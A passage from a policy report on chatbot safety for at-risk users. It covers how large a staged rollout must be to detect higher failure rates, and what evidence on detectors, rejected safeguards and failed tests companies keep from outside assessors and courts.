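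The provider can release the new version to a small group first, but the group has to be large enough to reveal a rise in failures. Suppose a service has ten million weekly users, 0.15% of them at risk, and the old model fails 5% of those at-risk users each week. A trial with 1% of users would include about 150 at-risk users a week. If the new model fails twice as many, the provider would need to examine about 180 at-risk users to have a good chance of noticing, which would take a little over a week. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would require about 3,900 and take six months. Trying the model on 10% of users would cut this to under three weeks, but would expose ten times as many at-risk users to a worse model each week. The provider should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

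### What outsiders still can't see

Companies hold most of whatever evidence exists for such a document. OpenAI has published more figures on self-harm than most developers, but outsiders can't check its detector's error rates in real traffic. They also don't know how many flagged conversations a person reads, how often reviewers decide against an alert, or what happens to users afterwards. Smaller companion services, which did worst in the simulations, have generally published even less.

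The largest gap in the evidence available to outside assessors is information about the safeguards a company rejected. A company may announce a new protection without saying when its staff first proposed it or why it waited. It may also publish the tests a model passed and omit those it failed. Without this information, an outside assessor can sometimes show that a company fell below good practice, but can rarely confirm that it did everything reasonably practicable.

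The lawsuits could reveal some of this, because the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. But courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before a public trial. eSafety can demand explanations without waiting for a death, though its codes do not guarantee that the public will see the answers. Even a provider's complete records usually don't show what happens after the user closes the chat.
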